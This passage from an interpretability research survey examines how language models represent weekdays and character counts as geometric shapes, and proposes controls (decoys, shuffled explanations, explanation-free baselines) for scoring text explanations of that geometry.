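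A successful move doesn't show how the model adds. Feucht and colleagues concluded that it adds whole numbers, but an explanation in which it rotates the circle predicts the same answer when the day moves from Monday to Tuesday.

Their predictions differ if the researcher changes the sum instead. Feucht and colleagues learned directions for sums from ordinary addition prompts such as "6+8=". They then used these directions to change the sum in questions about months. For example, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This shifted the model's answers towards the target months, as the whole-number explanation predicts. However, they had to make the change ten times its natural size, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

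### Moving the character count

Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lies on a curve in six dimensions. In their prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break.

They replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

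new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing the activation only within the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions.

A simulator could predict this effect from the explanation "the number of characters since the last line break". A space and "aluminum" take up nine characters, so the word fits only if the count is 41 or lower. The outcome is either a line break or no line break, and the Hellinger distance works for two outcomes as well as for eight.

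This experiment would test a claim about position but not about shape. Each move goes directly from one average to another, so the prediction is the same whether the curve between them is straight or bent.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two paths between the same two points in activation space. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, then replaced the model's activation with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between two days' averages.

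Along the curve, the model's answer changed gradually from one day to the next, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped from one day to a distant one, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unusual the outputs were by fitting a second curve through the model's normal outputs and adding up the steered outputs' distances from it. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

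| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Comparing routes could give credit for a claim about shape. If an explanation correctly claims that ages lie along a bent curve, a simulator can predict that the midpoint of the straight line between two distant ages won't behave like the age halfway between them, whereas an explanation that puts the ages on a straight line would lead it to predict that the midpoint will behave like that age. A score for position along the curve can't distinguish these explanations.

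The order of the days also affects the prediction. On a ring in calendar order, the days between Monday and Thursday are Tuesday and Wednesday in one direction, and Sunday, Saturday and Friday in the other. In alphabetical order, they are Saturday and Sunday in one direction, and Friday, Wednesday and Tuesday in the other.

The score has to depend on which day appears at which point. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sampled random points from a weekday curve, including points between days, and used them to steer models that were answering unrelated prompts. A judge model rated whether the answers mentioned days, read fluently and followed the prompt, and the score also rewarded a variety of days. Out of a maximum of 2, the curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, 1.73 in Qwen-3.5-4B and 1.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the models to mention days scored 1.87, 1.80 and 1.86. The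 curve steers well, but a curve through the same seven averages in alphabetical order might score just as well, because the score rewards any mixture of days.

### Continuous circle or seven states

"The days lie on a continuous circle" and "there are seven separate states arranged in a circle" are different explanations of the same picture. Both put the seven days in the same places, so they predict the same output for every move from one day to another. All 294 combinations that Engels and colleagues tested are moves of this kind. Any score calculated only from those seven days must therefore be equal for both explanations, including scores for predicted positions and distances.

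The two explanations make different predictions only when the activation is between two days. The table shows idealised predictions for "What day is two days after Monday?" as the activation moves from Monday to Tuesday. The continuous explanation predicts a steady change from Wednesday to Thursday, while the seven-state explanation predicts a sudden switch halfway.

| Position | Continuous circle | Seven states | Hellinger distance between them |
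|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100% Wednesday | 100% Wednesday | 0 |
| A quarter of the way | 75% Wednesday, 25% Thursday | 100% Wednesday | 0.37 |
| Halfway | 50% each | 50% each | 0 |
| Three quarters of the way | 25% Wednesday, 75% Thursday | 100% Thursday | 0.37 |
| Tuesday | 100% Thursday | 100% Thursday | 0 |

Testing only the midpoint between two days could therefore miss the difference. The quarter points are more informative, but the researcher also has to record all the probabilities, because the most likely answer at each quarter point is the same under both explanations. Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles and 21 radii in Mistral but recorded only the top answer, so they could conclude that the angle determines the day but could not tell whether the change between days is gradual.

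### Steps at layer 2

In the more detailed test, Gupta and colleagues moved the activation on the day's name around a fitted curve in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on the output and on the activations at layer 28. Both changed little near each day and quickly between days, as the seven-state explanation predicts. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

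They also measured how strongly a very small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Changes along the curve had 3.7 times as much effect at points between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so Gupta and colleagues take the spokes as a sign that only the seven days are natural states of the model.

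This explains why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes. They steered at layer 28, on the token where the model is about to answer, so little computation was left to turn a gradual change into a step. On the same arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues found steps when they moved the day's name at layer 2 and a smooth change when they moved the answer at layer 28. The smooth result comes from changing the answer, so it is weak evidence that the day in the question has meaningful values between Monday and Tuesday.

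The steps aren't conclusive either, because a model could represent the day continuously at layer 2 and round it to the nearest day in a later layer. The contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer, which suggests that later layers do at least some of the rounding. For an intervention score, though, a continuous explanation would have to include the rounding to predict the output correctly.

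### What could lie between two days

A better test is to ask what a position between two days would mean. It would most naturally be a time of day, with late Tuesday lying partway to Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues found only small shifts of this kind in Llama, and 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

They then tested whether the model uses the small shift that remains. They gave Llama 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. If the circle were a continuous clock, moving the day halfway to its neighbour should change the predicted time by about 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). They also made a move of the same size in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" prompts. This changed the predicted time by 1.8 hours one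 way and 1.1 hours the other.

This is the strongest evidence against the clock explanation, because moving the activation in a different direction does change the model's predicted hour. It also shows how the proposed score could help decide between two explanations. A simulator given "a continuous clock" would predict a large change in the hour, while one given "seven separate states" would predict no change. The second prediction would be closer to the measurement.

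Sentences that hedge between two days moved the activation towards the centre, which suggests that a position between two days does not represent the model's uncertainty about which one is right. As the wording shifted to favour the other day, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. The pattern held for several ways of expressing uncertainty, although the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

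Gupta and colleagues also searched 32,799 excerpts of web text for activations that fell between those for the days of the week, in case the gaps represented something they hadn't thought of. After they subtracted the shift caused by the preceding text, the activations formed seven separate clusters, with few between them.

### The remaining case for a continuous shape

Gupta and colleagues list several limits. Nobody knows exactly what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark natural activations. The fitted curve may take a poor route between the days, and the high sensitivity there would then partly reflect the choice of curve. Words related to weekdays account for much of the effect on the output, although a weaker pattern with seven steps remains without them. Most importantly, weekdays are among the features most likely to have separate states, because there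 are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work.

The case for continuity is stronger for such concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they steered along a curve of car positions, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the frames. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. This correlation is weaker evidence than the frames, because they calculated the output probabilities from distances between activations, whereas the network generates the frames itself.

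*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a test with natural intermediate values in models that process both images and text. As the images changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, their representations moved gradually from yellow to red. The path looked straight in the plane of the two end colours, which supports a continuous axis between them, not a closed colour wheel.

For colours, a researcher can compare the effects of steering with those of real inputs. If moving the activation halfway from yellow to red has the same effect as an image of something orange, the space between yellow and red has a meaning that an explanation can state and a simulator can predict. For Monday and Tuesday, no ordinary input corresponds to orange. The activations for the two most plausible substitutes, late hours and divided plans, turned out not to lie between those of the two days.

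## Checking that the score comes from the explanation

A simulator already has information about the calendar, so it may score well on predicted positions, distances or steering effects without using the geometric part of an explanation. Scores for single latents have a similar weakness, and the checks for it can be adapted to geometric scores.

### Rules that never read the explanation

Chen examined how evaluation pipelines build their test items and whether this gives away the correct answers. To test this, Chen applied simple rules that use only facts such as a token's position or the number of marked tokens, not the explanation or the excerpt's words.

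The clearest case is Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small. The activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation falls on the centre token in 91.3 percent of them. The centre token therefore nearly always has a mark in activating excerpts and almost never has one in the others. Across 500 latents, the rule "answer yes if the centre token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

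Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version applied. The centre rule's exact score is therefore uncertain. With randomly placed marks in the non-activating excerpts, the rule scored 0.880, and its lead over the models was no longer clear. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their position, scored 0.969, so the marks can still distinguish the excerpts without the explanation. Non-activating excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9.

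Simulation scoring has a different shortcut. OpenAI's published data lists each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for all others scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it never saw the order of the excerpts. Still, a simulator could beat GPT-4's score without identifying any relevant tokens.

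Splitting the simulation score into two parts makes this visible:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the true and predicted variance that lie between excerpts. Only the first term gives credit for finding the right tokens inside an excerpt.

Chen also built test items without the position shortcut by cutting 64-token windows from web text at random offsets. On these windows, Jev scored 0.331 across 49 latents with the real explanations and 0.013 with other latents' explanations. The best rule based on a fixed position scored 0.015. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from the first term. A simulator can therefore get most of its score from the explanation if the test items don't have the position shortcut.

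Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the score is higher than the best rule achieves on the same items without any explanation, and falls to that rule's level or lower when a different explanation is swapped in.

The evidence so far gives reason to doubt the level of a score, but it hasn't shown that the shortcuts change which latents rank highest. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73. In the few fuzzing items where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, the language models mostly gave the right one.

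Another problem is that the score may not fall when the explanation is made worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested this by corrupting the labels. One corruption randomly doubled the number of inputs labelled with the concept, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The correlation fell for 99.9 percent of neurons on randomly sampled inputs, but for only 60 percent on top-and-random text, the usual choice for simulation scoring. A deliberately wrong explanation is also useful in a geometric test, to check whether the score falls.

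### How much the choice of text changes a score

Even with no shortcut, a score can depend heavily on which excerpts the researcher uses. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each latent in Pythia-160M on five random draws of ten excerpts from the 100 that activated it most strongly. The average simulation score was 0.522 in the best draw and −0.124 in the worst.

One latent received almost the same explanation in all five draws, and its detection score was 0.650 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Since the explanation hardly changed, the researchers attribute this variation to the excerpts used for scoring.

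In their breakdown of the variance in simulation scores for Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 50 percent, the source of the text for 38 percent and the type of SAE for 2 percent. Their main text gives 59 percent for the draw and under 7 percent for the type of SAE. The estimates are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices, but in both sets the type of SAE explains far less of the variance than the draw. The ten best latents in one draw also overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict.

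To summarise reliability, they used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents),

where the variance within latents comes from repeating the test. For simulation scores it was 0.86 when they reworded the explanations and about zero when they redrew the excerpts. They recommend repeating the test and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a sign of unreliable scores. They also ask researchers to report the source of the text, how they selected excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

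Researchers should likewise compute a geometric score on several sets of sentences and report the range. When comparing two explanations, they should use the same sentences for both, so that an easy or difficult set affects both scores equally.

### Controls for a geometric score

The six controls below are adapted from these checks and from methods for comparing neural networks. No one has yet applied all six to text explanations of a feature's geometry.

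| Control | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The same explanation without its geometric clause | The simulator already knows the arrangement from the label |
| A decoy with the right members in a wrong order or on a wrong shape | The simulator ignores the geometric clause |
| A shuffled explanation, taken from another feature | The question or the test items give away the answer |
| Values held out when fitting the shape | The fitting step produced the shape |
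| Scores for random orders | A lucky guess could score as well |
| Matched freedom, with the same number of dimensions and fitted parameters for every explanation | Extra dimensions improved the fit |

A simulator may have learned other arrangements besides the calendar, such as the pitch spiral that Marjieh and colleagues recovered, so it could answer correctly without the geometric clause in an explanation. The researcher should therefore score "days of the week, arranged in a closed loop in calendar order" and "days of the week" on the same questions. Only the difference between the two scores can be credited to the clause.

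A similar comparison undermined some tests of methods that translate activations into words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests with questions such as which currency a country uses, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent correctly from the original text alone, while two published methods that used activations reached 64 and 38 percent. Ministral 8B answered 68 percent correctly from the text, and the two methods reached 61 and 27 percent. The tests couldn't show that the methods read anything from the activations, because the models did at least as well using the text and their own knowledge.

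A decoy should have the same length and style as the real explanation and differ only in its geometric claim. For weekdays, alphabetical order is a poor choice because it has a mean resultant length of 0.47 on the ideal circle. Taking every second day (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday) is better because it has a mean resultant length of exactly 0. To test a claim about shape, the decoy could put the days on a straight line from Monday to Sunday.

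The decoy is most informative alongside the explanation without the clause:

| Real explanation | Without the clause | Decoy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The clause is right and supplied the arrangement |
| High | High | Low | The clause is right, but the simulator didn't need it |
| High | High | High | The simulator ignored the clause |
| Low | High | Low | The clause is wrong, or the simulator misread it |

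For single latents, a shuffled explanation usually brings the score down to chance, as random explanations did in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, but in a position test the score might barely fall. If the prompt lists the seven days and asks for their angles on a circle, a simulator can answer correctly even after reading an explanation about sports. Asking for distances avoids mentioning a circle, but the day names still reveal the order.

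A linear map can place well-separated days in any order, so the researcher should hold out whole days when fitting it. Suppose the average activations for the seven days point in seven directions at right angles to each other, with no ring. If the researcher fits the smallest map that puts six of the days at their positions on a calendar ring, the seventh lands near the centre, one sixth of the radius away on the side opposite its correct position. If the activations do form a flat ring, the seventh lands in the gap between its neighbours. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by fitting the map seven times, leaving out a different day each time.

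The explainer also needs text that is separate from the test excerpts. Chen found that delphi selected both sets with the same random seed, and so gave the explainer 10 of the 50 test excerpts.

**Random orders.** Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general recipe for turning shuffled scores into a comparison with chance. After K shuffles, they estimate the probability of getting a score this high by chance as

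p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

They also rescale the score so that zero has a clear meaning. If τ is the score that marks the top 5 percent of the shuffled results, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. For seven evenly spaced days, listing every order gives a τ of 0.78 on the mean resultant length. The correct order keeps its score of 1, an order with one pair of neighbours swapped falls from 0.89 to 0.50, and the alphabetical ring falls from 0.47 to 0.

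The correction can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with image models and found a correlation of 0.89 between the Procrustes similarity and the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.39. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration.

For the weekday circle, the researcher should shuffle the seven day names, not the labels of individual sentences, because sentences about the same day aren't independent. The test also has to account for any search for the best result. A random order has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar at one layer, but an 8.5 percent chance of matching in at least one of 32 independent layers. The true chance would be lower because neighbouring layers are similar, and repeating the whole search on each shuffle measures it directly.

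Explanations should be compared using the same number of coordinates, because extra coordinates can raise the score even if they are random. A linear map from d random coordinates to the weekday ring explains, on average, d / 6 of the variance in the seven positions, which is 33 percent with two coordinates, 67 percent with four and 100 percent with six. An explanation that describes a six-dimensional curve could therefore score higher than one that describes a circle, even if it is no more accurate. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) demonstrates the effect with unrelated random data, where some common similarity measures gave nearly perfect scores at certain combinations of sample size and dimension.

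The simplest fix is to request the same number of coordinates under every explanation and align them the same way. If the explanations need different numbers of dimensions, each score should have its own random baseline.

### An example report for the weekday circle

The following report and its scores are invented for illustration. The explanation being tested is "Names of the days of the week. The seven days form a closed loop in calendar order, with roughly equal gaps."

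1. The researcher chooses layer 8 in advance and finds the plane of the circle from one set of sentences. In the leave-one-out test, each day lands within 15 degrees of its expected place.
2. The explainer sees examples from the same set, spread evenly over the seven days.
3. For scoring, the researcher prepares five new sets of sentences. In each set, every day appears in the same sentences.
4. For presence, the simulator predicts the feature's strength on web text cut at random offsets. The score is the ordinary simulation score.
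5. For position, the simulator places the seven days on a circle. The score is the mean resultant length, after choosing the better direction round the circle.
6. For shape, the simulator estimates the distance between each pair of days, from a prompt that doesn't mention a circle. The score is the correlation with the measured distances.
7. The researcher repeats steps 4 to 6 with the clause removed, with a decoy and with an explanation from another feature. The decoy for presence and position uses the every-second-day order, and the one for shape uses a straight line.

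| Claim | Full explanation (range over five sets) | Clause removed | Decoy | Another feature's explanation | Explanation-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.68) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.05, from the best position rule |
| Position | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 1 of 360 orders scores as high |
| Shape | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1 of 360 orders scores as high |

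The presence score supports the label "days of the week" because it is far above the scores for both the best position rule and another feature's explanation. Removing or falsifying the geometry barely changes the score, as expected, because the geometry does not affect when the feature is active.

The position score of 0.98 is too high to plausibly be luck, since only one order in 360 would match it. But the simulator did just as well without the clause, and almost as well with an explanation of something else, so the score can't be credited to the explanation. The decoy's low score shows that the simulator did follow the clause when the clause gave a different order.

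For shape, the clause raised the score from 0.71 to 0.95. The order of the days doesn't determine whether the network places Sunday next to Monday or at the far end of a line, and without the clause the simulator's distances were a compromise between the two. The gain is much larger than the variation between sets of sentences. The straight-line decoy is more useful here than the random-order baseline, because it keeps the days in calendar order but has the wrong shape.

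Averaging the three scores would give 0.85 for the full explanation and 0.77 without the clause. The averages alone would not show that the whole gain came from the claim about shape.

### When the geometric clause adds nothing

A clause may be true even if removing it leaves the score unchanged. In the example, the measured activations form a ring in calendar order, and a clause that contradicted this order scored badly. The explanation therefore states the order correctly, but the position score is no evidence that stating it helped. If removing the clause leaves the score unchanged and a decoy scores just as high, the test hasn't checked the clause at all.

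On an ideal weekday ring, the label alone may score 1, the maximum, so adding a clause can't improve the score. If a network arranged the days alphabetically, a simulator that assumed calendar order would score 0.47, and a correct clause could raise that by as much as 0.53. Tests of explainers should therefore include features whose arrangement isn't common knowledge, such as the ringing pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts.

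The researcher could also hide the names by replacing the seven days with the letters A to G in a random order and rewriting the explanation to match, for example "a closed loop in the order D, A, F, C, G, B, E". Without the clause giving the order, the simulator would have to guess among the 360 possible orders. A high score with the clause would show that the text contains enough information to reconstruct the ring, which makes this a stricter test than the one with real names. It wouldn't show that the clause tells someone who already knows the calendar anything new about the order.

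A clause is worth dropping for length only if the reader could have guessed what it says. Someone who knows the order of the days still can't tell from the label "days of the week" whether a particular network arranges them in a ring, a line or seven unrelated directions. An explanation for that reader should keep "in a closed loop", even if it drops "in calendar order".
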